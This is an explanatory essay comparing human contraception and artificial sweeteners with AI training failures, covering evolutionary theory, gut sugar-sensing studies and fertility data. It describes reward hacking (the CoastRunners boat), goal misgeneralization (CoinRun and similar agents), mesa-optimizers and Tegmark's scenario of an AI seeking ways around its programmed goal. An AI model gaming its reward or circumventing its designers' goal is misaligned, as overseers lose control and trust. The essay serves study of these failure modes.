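# Human contraception and sweet tastes: specification gaming or goal misgeneralization of evolutionary fitness?

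## Natural selection, human drives and two ways training can go wrong

Contraception and calorie-free sweeteners let people satisfy an evolved desire while avoiding the result that made the desire useful to their ancestors. Throughout human history, people who raised more children passed more of their genes to later generations. Their living descendants take hormonal pills to have sex without conceiving and drink diet soda to taste sweetness without taking in energy, and most of them do so knowingly.

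Biologists and anthropologists argued over this puzzle first. Researchers in AI safety, who study how artificial intelligence could come to act against its makers' intentions, later took it up as a precedent. They argue that natural selection, whose only criterion of success is reproduction, produced creatures who care about other things, and that training a machine could create a similar mismatch. They disagree about which kind of failure the precedent illustrates, mainly whether it is specification gaming or goal misgeneralization.

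### Fitness, the ancestral environment and proxies

According to the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, natural selection requires reproduction, inheritance, variation, and differences in the rate of reproduction caused by that variation (Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*). Because the variation must cause the difference, a couple having ten children through luck is not evidence of selection. The anthropologist Donald Symons therefore treats fitness as a property of a design, meaning the average number of offspring that animals built in a certain way leave (Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*).

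Relatives share genes, so the count has to include them too. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out that a gene that inclines its bearer to help a relative tends to spread when r × b > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Inclusive genetic fitness, or fitness for short, measures both an organism's own reproduction and its effect on its relatives' reproduction. For example, a worker bee's barbed stinger tears her body apart when it comes loose, but genes for barbed stingers can spread because the queen she defends carries copies of them, as the psychologist Steven Pinker explains in *Against Nature*.

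An adaptation is a trait that spread because it solved a recurring problem better than its rivals. The term describes the trait's history, so the human taste for sugar, in Symons's example, is an adaptation whether or not it benefits anyone today.

The trait's usefulness depended on its ancestral environment, the conditions under which selection shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides define this environment as a statistical composite of the past conditions relevant to the trait, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. It is therefore not a single place or time, and the ancestral environment of the eye differs somewhat from that of language. For most human traits, they accept "Pleistocene" as shorthand, after the epoch that ended nearly 12,000 years ago, before farming had transformed how people lived.

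Animals have no sense organ that detects fitness, so they pursue proxies, which are things that go along with fitness in familiar conditions. Sweetness was one such proxy because sweet foods like fruit and honey reliably held energy, which mattered when food was scarce. Tooby and Cosmides describe another proxy, which failed when conditions changed. People appear to judge kinship partly by who shared their first years of life, and they lose sexual interest in those companions, which protected their ancestors from inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where unrelated children grew up together in small groups, the same mechanism left them without sexual interest in one another. The mechanism still worked as before, but early companionship was no longer a good sign of kinship.

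### Reward, gradient descent and distribution shift

Two processes shape what a person wants, and they run at very different speeds. Selection between generations changes which genes are common, and so the kind of brain a baby is born with. Within a lifetime, the person learns to repeat actions that bring pleasure and avoid those that bring pain. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes such systems as nested loops. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but its outcomes (death, or failure to reproduce) are final. The inner loop learns fast, but from signals that may be misleading.

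A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by gradient descent. They choose a formula L that measures the network's error. A computer calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower L, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the error and η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step a great many times.

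In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent, such as a character in a video game, and a rule written by the engineers assigns a number, called reward, after certain events. Each update makes actions that led to more reward more likely. "Reward" can therefore mean an animal's pleasure or a number in a program, and the comparison between evolution and AI training relies on this double meaning.

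What an agent learns may depend on accidental features of its training conditions, and this becomes visible only when those conditions change, which researchers call distribution shift. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns reward for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" therefore earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two goals would lead the agent to different places. Cheap sugar, and later artificial sweeteners, were a similar shift for the human sweet tooth.

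### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Specification gaming, which many authors call reward hacking, means scoring well on the rule that grades behaviour without achieving the rule's purpose. It happens because the rule, or specification, fails to capture what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of around sixty examples, and the best known comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race as quickly as possible, and to encourage it on the way they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to steer in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

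Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent trained with correct feedback competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. The feedback fits more than one goal, and the agent learns one that its designers did not intend. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin at the far right, past various obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and saw the same behaviour.

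The CoastRunners boat kept collecting reward as it circled. The CoinRun agent usually missed its reward once the coin had moved, even though the reward rule was exactly the one the researchers wanted. Langosco and colleagues think failures like CoinRun's may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills when its environment changes can use them to bring about very bad outcomes.

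### From evolutionary psychology to AI training

The comparison grew out of a dispute among researchers who study human behaviour. By the 1980s, many of them were testing whether people's behaviour raises their fitness in present circumstances. Two researchers compared the number of children in Tibetan households where a woman had several husbands with the number in households where she did not. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that a single underlying rule, such as maximizing the number of offspring one rears to maturity, might explain the whole variety of social customs.

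Symons replied that no such rule could exist in a brain, any more than a chess program could consist of the single instruction "win". He also pointed out that people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could. They know this because they can see ordinary couples nearby with very large families, and they choose not to copy them. He did not expect new temptations to serve fitness either, and cited a report on the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. To get half a day's supply of tobacco and cannabis, some of them walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back.

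Tooby and Cosmides traced the mistake to confusing the past selection that built people's psychological mechanisms with the behaviour those mechanisms produce under present conditions. Evolution's "goal" is a figure of speech for that selection, so we can't infer from it what a person is trying to do. Symons went further, arguing that since no designer wanted creatures to maximize their fitness, there is no fitness-maximizing track for people to stray from. Pinker brought the argument to general readers, using contraception as one of his main examples. In his account, people want health, lovers, children and friends, and those wants tended to spread genes in the world where they evolved.

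Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, discussed this work in two 2007 essays. The first, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes its title from a phrase by Tooby and Cosmides. Its main example is the taste bud, which steered foragers towards scarce sugar and fat and now steers their descendants towards ice cream, which has more sugar, fat and salt than anything the foragers ate.

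In the second, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection did not produce minds that want only fitness. Such minds would eat to reproduce and would see no point in sex with birth control. His answer is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could reason about distant consequences. These animals could not work out that sugary food eaten in autumn becomes fat that helps them survive winter and mate in spring, but they could learn from a pleasant taste, which is immediate. When brains that could plan appeared, they planned how to get the rewards already in place, because evolution works by piecemeal changes and could not rebuild the whole system around a new goal. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

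Symons, following Cosmides and Tooby, held that a brain could not be a general fitness maximizer even in theory. Yudkowsky thinks a mind that values only reproduction is possible in principle, but that evolution was too clumsy to build one. If he is right, a different process for training machines might succeed where evolution did not.

Neither essay discusses the training of neural networks. The physicist Max Tegmark drew a parallel with AI (Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*). He wrote that people learned from Darwin what their genes had "optimized" them for, and now routinely thwart it with contraceptives. Similarly, the need to avoid starvation took the form of a desire for sweet foods, which people satisfy with diet soda. In his analogy, the goal that programmers give a machine corresponds to the genes. Once the machine understands itself well enough, it may find that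 goal as banal as people find compulsive reproduction, and look for a way around it. Because Tegmark's worry was about self-knowledge, it would apply even to a machine whose surroundings never changed.

Hubinger and colleagues turned the comparison into a model of training. They call a system an optimizer if it searches among possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too, with an objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. In their biological illustration, evolution is the base optimizer. Plants only carry out inherited routines, but human brains plan for their own objectives. Deciding not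 to have children is a possible example of a mismatch between those objectives and evolutionary fitness.

They gave the name "inner alignment" to the task of matching the network's objective to the training objective, and distinguished it from "outer alignment", the task of matching the training objective to what the designers want. They claimed little for the biology, describing it in a footnote as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Even as an existence proof, one case can show only that an optimizing process may produce an optimizer with other aims, and it gives no estimate of how often gradient descent will do so.

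Writers now use the example to support rival positions. Langosco and colleagues treat it as an illustration of goal misgeneralization, in which fitness was the training objective but people learned to care about proxies such as food and love more than the number of their descendants. Tegmark's description of people who "hack" their reward mechanism by exploiting its loopholes fits specification gaming better, with pleasure as the faulty score and diet soda as a way to earn it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats the two failures as separate ways in which people could lose control of AI, and compares badly specified goals to laws with loopholes. Other writers doubt the comparison between evolution and AI training. Some repeat Symons's point that fitness was never anybody's goal, some find it strange to call a species of more than eight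 billion an evolutionary failure, and some think that selection among genomes has too little in common with gradient descent.

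## What sugar, sweeteners and contraceptives do to nutrition and reproduction

Writers who use humanity as an example of training gone wrong tend to mention ice cream, diet soda and birth control together, but the three have different effects. Sugar still supplies the energy that a sweet taste has always signalled, but people with plenty of food gain little from more of it. Sweeteners such as sucralose supply the taste and almost no energy. Contraceptives preserve the pleasure of sex but prevent conception. Sweeteners, which imitate the old signal most completely, probably reduce fitness the least.

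### Sugar in abundance

Refined sugar is at least as rich in energy as honey, so its sweetness is still an accurate sign of energy, as honey's was for foragers. But the rest of the diet has changed. In rich countries food seldom runs short, so the body keeps the fat it stores for lean times.

The average American ate less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and now eats more than 100, according to *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (Tan, Sisti and colleagues, 2020). A hundred pounds a year is about 124 grams a day, or roughly 500 kilocalories, which is a fifth or more of what most adults need. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes "catastrophic increases" in processed food high in sugar and fat in both developed and developing countries, and links them to a wide range of metabolic disorders.

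Overeating clearly harms health, but its harm to fitness is harder to establish. It contributes to type 2 diabetes and heart disease, which mostly strike after the years in which people have children. Genes that make someone ill at sixty can therefore spread almost as easily as genes that do not, though an ill grandparent can give less help to the family. Obesity can also reduce fitness by making it harder to conceive. Still, someone who eats too much sugar and raises four children has higher fitness than a slim neighbour who raises one.

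### How a sweetener imitates sugar

The taste cells on the tongue that detect sweetness carry a receptor made of two joined proteins, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3. When a molecule binds to the receptor, the receptor changes shape and starts a chain of reactions inside the cell. Near the end of the chain, a channel called TRPM5 opens and excites the cell, which passes a signal to a nerve leading to the brain. The cell responds to any molecule that fits the receptor, regardless of how much energy the molecule provides. In the ancestral environment, nearly all the molecules that fitted it well were sugars.

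Sucralose separates sweetness from nutrition more fully than sugar does. Chemists make it from table sugar (sucrose) by replacing three small groups of atoms with chlorine. It is about 600 times as sweet as sugar, so about 60 milligrams can match the sweetness of the 35 grams of sugar in a can of cola. Most sucralose passes through the body unchanged. Acesulfame K, another common sweetener, is not a modified sugar, but it binds to the same sweet taste receptor.

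Mice don't choose food by taste alone, so even a good sweetener does not substitute for sugar indefinitely. Tan and colleagues gave each mouse two bottles, one containing glucose (the sugar that cells mainly burn) and the other the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations that mice find about equally attractive. At first the mice licked both bottles at similar rates, but after 48 hours they drank almost exclusively from the one with sugar.

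The researchers then repeated the test with mice bred to lack the sweet receptor and with others that lacked TRPM5. These animals cannot taste sweetness, but they also came to prefer the sugar, so they must have distinguished the two drinks without relying on the tongue.

### The sugar sensor in the gut

Tan and colleagues looked in the brains of mice for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after a burst of activity. Sugar produced strong Fos labelling in a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the internal organs, but sweetener and plain water did not. Sugar had the same effect whether the mice drank it or the researchers put it straight into the gut. The signal travels from the gut to the brainstem along the vagus nerve, and it disappeared when the researchers cut that nerve.

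Two further experiments tested whether these brainstem neurons cause the preference or merely accompany it. In the first, the researchers used a toxin to stop the neurons from passing on signals. The treated mice still liked sweetness, choosing sweet drinks over water, but when offered both sugar and sweetener they drank equal amounts of each, even after prolonged testing.

In the other experiment, the researchers altered the same neurons so that a drug, clozapine, would switch them on. They offered the mice cherry and grape drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and then put clozapine in the less sweet one. That flavour's share of what the mice drank rose from 18 to 61 per cent. Ordinary mice, whose neurons did not respond to the drug, hardly changed their choice (from 19 to 21 per cent). The drinks tasted as sweet as before, but the mice had learned to prefer the one that came with the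 gut's signal.

The review *Sweet Taste Is Complex* distinguishes an inborn attraction to sweetness from a learned preference for sugar, which uses different circuits. Natural selection produced the attraction over generations. A mouse acquires the preference in a day or two, and this is a case of learning within a lifetime correcting an inherited taste that artificial sweeteners had misled.

The correction has limits, because the gut does not measure energy either. Tan and colleagues gave mice a modified form of glucose, called MDG, which the gut absorbs but the body cannot burn. The mice came to prefer it to sweetener, as they had with real glucose. Fructose, which makes up half of table sugar and does supply energy, did not produce a preference. The difference is due to a protein called SGLT1, which carries glucose and a few similar molecules, but not fructose, through the gut wall. When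 the researchers blocked SGLT1 with a drug, most of the nerve's response to glucose disappeared.

The gut therefore also relies on a proxy. This proxy is better than sweetness because a molecule has to reach the place where the body absorbs sugar to trigger the gut's response, but a chemist could design a sugar substitute that does so. Tan and colleagues suggest a new class of sweeteners that would activate both the tongue and the gut, in the hope of moderating people's appetite for sugar.

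Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, recorded from the whole vagus nerve while they ran different solutions through the intestines of anaesthetized mice. The nerve responded to sucralose, acesulfame K and saccharin. Tan and colleagues had found that fewer than 1 per cent of the roughly 200 vagal neurons that responded to glucose also responded to acesulfame K. Both results can be true if sweeteners excite mostly other neurons.

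Buchanan and colleagues traced the difference to cells in the gut lining that connect directly to the vagus nerve. Sugar makes these cells release glutamate, a common chemical messenger, whereas sucralose acts through a different one. Mice prefer sugar to sweetener only while the glutamate signal is working. The route to the brain is less certain. *Learning of food preferences*, another review, cites several studies in which mice or rats still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the branches of the vagus nerve below the diaphragm.

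Nearly all of this evidence comes from rodents, but Buchanan and colleagues also grew gut tissue from one human donor, and it released glutamate in response to sugar but not sucralose. Charles Zuker, who led the Tan study, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, the medical institute that funds his laboratory. A recent review of sweeteners in childhood, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, accepts that sweetness and calories can act as separate rewards, but notes that the animal work does not establish what drives children's choices. People, unlike mice, can also know from the label that a drink has no calories, and those who pick diet drinks usually do so for that reason.

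### Sweeteners and body weight

The evidence on whether sweeteners help people lose weight is mixed. In 2023 a World Health Organization (WHO) guideline, *Use of non-sugar sweeteners*, advised against using them to control weight. In the randomized trials pooled for the guideline, most of which lasted three months or less, adults who used sweeteners ended up about 0.7 kilograms lighter than those who did not. This difference appeared mainly in trials where sweeteners replaced sugar and people took in less energy as a result.

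By contrast, in studies that followed people for years without assigning their diets, those who used more sweetener were more likely to become obese and develop type 2 diabetes. But people who are already gaining weight have the most reason to switch to diet drinks, so the weight gain may explain the sweetener use rather than the reverse. The WHO acknowledged this problem and made its recommendation conditional. Tan and colleagues call the overall effect of sweeteners on sugar consumption and craving "negligible", and think this may be because the gut does not respond to sweeteners as it does to sugar. That explanation fits the mouse results, but nobody has shown that it accounts for what populations eat.

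For the comparison with AI, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Sweetness in diet soda no longer indicates energy at all, yet a well-fed person who drinks it has few or no fewer descendants as a result, because the missing energy would have done them no good. Only a hungry person would be worse off drinking it instead of sugared soda.

### Contraception and the birth rate

Sex led to children often enough in the ancestral environment that a desire for sex could largely take the place of a desire to reproduce. Contraceptives break that link, the pill mainly by preventing the ovaries from releasing an egg and condoms by keeping sperm from reaching one. The pleasure of sex is immediate, but a pregnancy goes unnoticed for weeks. The body therefore has no quick signal, like the one sugar produces in the gut, that could teach the brain that protected sex doesn't lead to pregnancy.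 People already know this, which is usually why they use contraception.

The number of people using modern contraceptives rose from 552 million in 1994 to 871 million in 2024, according to UN DESA (2025), the United Nations department that tracks population. Nearly 78 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 who want to avoid pregnancy now use a modern method, compared with about 70 per cent thirty years ago. In sub-Saharan Africa the share nearly doubled, from 29 to 57 per cent.

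Over the same period the total fertility rate fell. This is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates held. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries are below 2.1, the level at which a population with low mortality replaces itself, and the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs puts China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine below 1.0.

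The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think world fertility had likely fallen below replacement by 2026. The abstract of their paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, a news report on the paper, reports that they put the world's replacement level at about 2.2 children per woman, because child mortality and the ratio of boys to girls at birth vary between countries. The UN's projection for 2026 is slightly above that level, at 2.23, but the two economists argue that UN statistics lag behind the recent fall.

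Contraception is the means of this decline but explains it poorly. The French birth rate began to fall in the late eighteenth century, well over a century before the pill went on sale in 1960, when couples had little more than withdrawal, abstinence and late marriage to limit births. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that none of the usual explanations fits the recent pattern, a fall concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women. They conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

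Many people who use contraception are not trying to have fewer children. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025) describes the purpose of contraception as letting people have the number of children they want and choose the time between pregnancies. Suppose a woman uses an implant for two years after her first child and still has the three children she would have had anyway. Her fitness is no lower, and it is higher if the gap keeps her and her children healthier. The health benefit is greatest for adolescent girls, for whom pregnancy is especially risky. The number of users alone is therefore a poor measure of how much reproduction contraception prevents.

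Sexual desire still often leads to pregnancies and births that nobody planned. About 121 million pregnancies a year were unintended between 2015 and 2019, or 48 per cent of all pregnancies, according to a study in *The Lancet* that the Indian news outlet Udayavani reported. Some of these pregnancies only came earlier than the parents wanted, and many ended in abortion, so the figure does not mean that half of all births are accidents.

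### Wanting children for their own sake

In *The Moral Animal*, the journalist Robert Wright argues that natural selection designed us "to love sex and then to love the consequences", though not necessarily to look forward to them. On this view, people didn't need to want a baby beforehand, because the baby came regardless and its parents then loved it. In his account, this arrangement faltered only when contraceptive technology arrived.

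The economist Bryan Caplan disputes this in a 2010 post on Econlib. He says the vast majority of women, and even a majority of men, admit to some degree of "baby fever". He also quotes God's promise in the Bible to give Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars, as evidence that people longed for many descendants thousands of years before Darwin. But a promise to a patriarch is weak evidence of what ordinary farmers wanted. One reader also asked why so many people use contraception if they crave hordes of children. Wright's account doesn't easily explain why French couples in the eighteenth century limited their families without any new technology.

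Recent surveys support Caplan on people's wish for children, but they support the sceptical reader on the number. The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) surveyed more than 108,000 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries for *Lives, Choices and Futures*. Xinhua's *Young people willing to marry and have children if affordable* (2026) reports that respondents rated joy and happiness as the most important reason for having children, and that 80 per cent called it important. Contributing to the future workforce ranked near the bottom. Respondents without children gave much the same answers as parents.

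In five of the seven groups of regions, the most common ideal was two children. Most people who fall short of their ideal blame circumstances. Seventy-two per cent rated economic and housing constraints as an important barrier, and 88 per cent said that financial security mattered for feeling ready to be a parent. An earlier UNFPA survey of 14,000 adults in 14 countries found that 32 per cent of women had experienced an unintended pregnancy, while 23 per cent had wanted a child at a time when they could not have one, according to the Philippine broadcaster GMA Network.

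The larger of these surveys reached only people with internet access, who tend to be richer and more urban, and people can name an ideal family size without having to raise the children. Even if the answers are accurate, they describe a wish that two children can satisfy, which is very different from wanting as many descendants as possible.

### Fewer children and later descendants

A falling birth rate does not by itself show that small families reduce fitness. Genes spread by leaving more copies than rival genes, so if every couple halved its family, none would gain or lose relative to the others. Testing whether small families reduce fitness requires comparing people who have few children with people who have many, over more than one generation, because a small family might lead to more descendants later. The ornithologist David Lack made this argument for birds in the 1940s. A pair that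 lays too many eggs may not be able to feed all the chicks, and can end up with fewer survivors than a pair that lays a moderate number. Human parents with two children can likewise spend more on each one's health and education.

For the strategy to work in humans, the advantage has to be large. A couple with five children, whose descendants have two children each, will have 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 great-grandchildren. A couple with two children will match that only if their children and grandchildren have about 3.2 children each (2 × 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 20). The better-supported children, and their own children in turn, would therefore need to have about 60% more children than their neighbours.

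*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) uses Swedish population records to follow the descendants of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. People who had few children had more successful descendants across four generations, by measures such as education and income, and the benefit was greatest in families that were already well off. But those descendants did not have more children. The number of children someone had strongly predicted their number of later descendants, so people with small families ended up with fewer.

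This is good evidence that limiting births lowers fitness in a society like twentieth-century Sweden, which had low child mortality and a welfare state that protected large families from the worst effects of poverty. Where many children die, spreading resources thinly could do more harm, so the result might differ. The study also counts only a person's own descendants and leaves out any help that childless people gave to nephews and nieces. That help would have to be very large to close the gap, since a niece shares only a quarter of one's genes and a child shares half. People who choose to have small families therefore do lose fitness, whether or not that means evolution has failed.

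Whether the loss will persist depends partly on heritability, the share of the variation between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Tropf and colleagues (2015), in *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, estimated it from the DNA of 6,758 women in Britain and the Netherlands. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children the women had, and about 15 per cent of the variation in their age at first birth. The method misses rare variants, so the true figures may be higher, but the margins of error are wide. The estimates apply only to the population and period they come from. Where custom or the lack of contraception gives almost everyone a large family, a genetic inclination to want children has less effect on how many children people have.

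Even modest heritability of family size can affect population growth over many generations. The UN's projections assume that birth rates in countries with small families will settle around a long-run level. Collins and Page (2019), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, replaced that assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. In the model, people from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so birth rates in countries with small families rise again and world population exceeds the UN forecast.

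Jason Collins had suggested this years earlier in a comment under Caplan's post, writing that if "baby fever" is partly genetic, people who have it will eventually dominate the population. Birth statistics show no such recovery so far. Of the 236 countries that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied, 219 have a country-specific downward trend, and none of these trends is levelling off. But an inherited change would take generations to appear, and in most countries the pill has been available for only two or three.

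## The case for calling it goal misgeneralization

The main reason for calling the human case goal misgeneralization is that people who keep their families small do so on purpose, with planning and skill, and their minds work at least as well as their ancestors' did. They usually leave fewer descendants than they could. Two papers define the term formally, and one adds a condition that matters for humans.

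### Two formal definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning. They call the reward used to train an agent its intended objective, R, and the reward the agent appears to seek its behavioural objective, R′. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, under changed conditions, the agent still acts capably but earns little of R because it appears to seek R′ instead.

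To make "appears to seek" precise, they compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. The system might be an agent, which acts so as to gain some reward, or a device, which has a fixed response to each situation and no reward in view. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of everything the system observed and did during a run. The probability of τ under each explanation is:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

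p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

p_agt(τ) is the probability that an agent seeking reward R would produce τ, averaged over every possible R and weighted by η_agt(R), the plausibility of R before anyone saw the behaviour. p_dev(τ) is calculated the same way over every possible fixed rule d. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, it earns low reward and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

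Suppose a woman takes the pill, switches to condoms when the pharmacy runs out, and gets an implant before a year abroad. A single goal, sex without pregnancy, explains all three choices. A device would need a separate rule for each, and such a long list of rules is not very plausible to begin with. Langosco and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation numerically for a simple grid world. Nobody has the numbers to do this for humans, so here the definition can only guide a judgement.

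In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any system that learns from a score. Two versions of a network, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, can do equally well on the training data and differ elsewhere. Which one the training produces depends on chance and on the kinds of solution the learner finds easiest. By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs if three things are true in the new setting:

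- The system has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system does well at the corresponding task without any adjustment. A system is capable of a task if it could learn to do it well with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this definition of capability provisional. Their definition of goal misgeneralization can apply to a system's behaviour even if the system has no desires and does not represent a goal internally.

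They add the condition about capability to the earlier definition. If a system pursues the wrong goal but could not have achieved the right one anyway, they count it as a failure of capability. In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned to do so by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one just as skilfully, even though it could observe its own reward falling, so this was goal misgeneralization. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of capability.

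### Testing the argument on contraception and sweeteners

The argument that humans fit these definitions has five premises: that the feedback our ancestors received was correct, that sex and sweetness correlated with fitness, that conditions then changed, that human abilities survived the change, and that people's present behaviour is consistent with a goal other than fitness.

The premise about feedback is the easiest to defend, provided that the training in question is selection between generations. A gene's score under selection is the number of copies it leaves, so it cannot score well without leaving copies, whereas the CoastRunners boat could collect points without finishing the race. Luck also affects the score, since a flood can drown a well-adapted family, but it averages out over many families and generations. This applies to both the desire for sex and the taste for sweetness.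 It would not apply if pleasure, the reward built into the brain, were treated as the feedback.

There is little doubt that the proxies worked. Sex often failed to produce a child, and never did during pregnancy or after menopause, but a proxy need not match its target exactly. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent earned reward for opening chests and used up one key on each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless. Sex resembles the keys because it was a necessary step towards reproduction. Sweetness was also a reliable sign of energy. A few African fruits contain proteins that taste intensely sweet and supply almost no energy, but they were too rare to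 make sweetness unreliable.

Conditions have clearly changed for humans, but people changed them themselves, whereas in most of the experiments the researchers changed the conditions. A game from the Shah paper is closer to the human case. An agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was clumsy, it always gained by chopping more. Once it became skilful, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Its skill had created conditions in which its habit was harmful, much as human ingenuity led to the pill and sucralose.

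The woodcutter kept learning and eventually began to chop sustainably. Natural selection is also still operating. In an online discussion, *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF* (inclusive genetic fitness), one commenter, like Jason Collins, expects selection to make people who pursue fitness directly more common, but accepts that they are a small minority now. If this is right, goal misgeneralization describes a stage in human history that may end. The label would still be correct for that stage, and Shah and colleagues use it in the same way for the woodcutter at the peak of its success, just before the forest disappeared. When they ran a version in which trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the woodcutter cut down every tree and could never recover.

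Human abilities have survived the change, and in most respects have grown. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization requires training conditions varied enough to teach robust skills, and people lived in deserts, forests and the Arctic long before they lived in cities. Parents in rich countries can also expect nearly all their children to survive, which no forager could. A healthy couple who wanted eight children could usually have them, so they meet Shah and colleagues' extra condition. A couple who want a child but cannot conceive do not meet it, so their childlessness is not goal misgeneralization. People who say they cannot afford another child are a harder case. Poorer families raise more children on less money, so many of these people probably mean they cannot afford to raise one the way they want. If so, they are pursuing a goal other than fitness.

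People's use of contraception also plausibly fits a goal other than fitness, though it is difficult to say which one. The goal can't be sex alone, because most people also want children and make sacrifices for them. "Sex, companionship and two or three children who do well in life" is closer. Langosco and colleagues had a similar difficulty with CoinRun, where the agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They ran further experiments to separate these goals, but they considered one plausible alternative to the intended goal enough.

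Both definitions also require worse performance on the intended goal. Contraception meets this requirement when it limits births, as the Swedish records show, but not when it only spaces them. Sweeteners meet it even less well, since drinking diet soda has little or no effect on how many descendants a well-fed person leaves. Diet soda would meet it if the intended goal were energy, but that changes the goal partway through the argument. Selection depended on how many descendants people left, not on how many calories they ate. A starving person who chose diet soda over sugar would meet the requirement, but starving people don't do this.

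The sweetener is therefore a good illustration of a proxy coming apart from its target and a poor illustration of failure. Contraception is both.

### Why proxies win

It may seem odd that correct feedback should favour a mind that ignores what the feedback measures. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two designs of mind, and daughters inherit their mother's design. Design S values sex and sweetness for their own sake. Design D values only descendants, and works out each time whether a meal or a partner will lead to more of them. The extra reasoning takes time and sometimes goes wrong, so D pays a small cost. These made-up figures give the average number of surviving children per woman:

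| | Design S | Design D |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral environment | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| With contraception | 1.4 | 4.0 |

In the ancestral environment, the ratio of S women to D women grows by a factor of 2.2/2.1, or about 1.048, each generation. If the two designs start with equal numbers, then after 100 generations (less than 3,000 years) there are about 105 S women for every D woman. Selection tracked the number of descendants accurately throughout, and it favored S women, who leave more descendants although they do not care how many they leave.

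Then contraceptives arrive. S women use them freely, while D women use them only when spacing births will help them raise more children. S women now have 1.4 children, although they have the same bodies as D women and could have 4.0. The ratio of D to S women therefore grows by a factor of 4.0/1.4, or about 2.86, each generation, and D women would outnumber S women within five generations. If D women died out long ago, however, selection cannot favour their design until something like it arises again.

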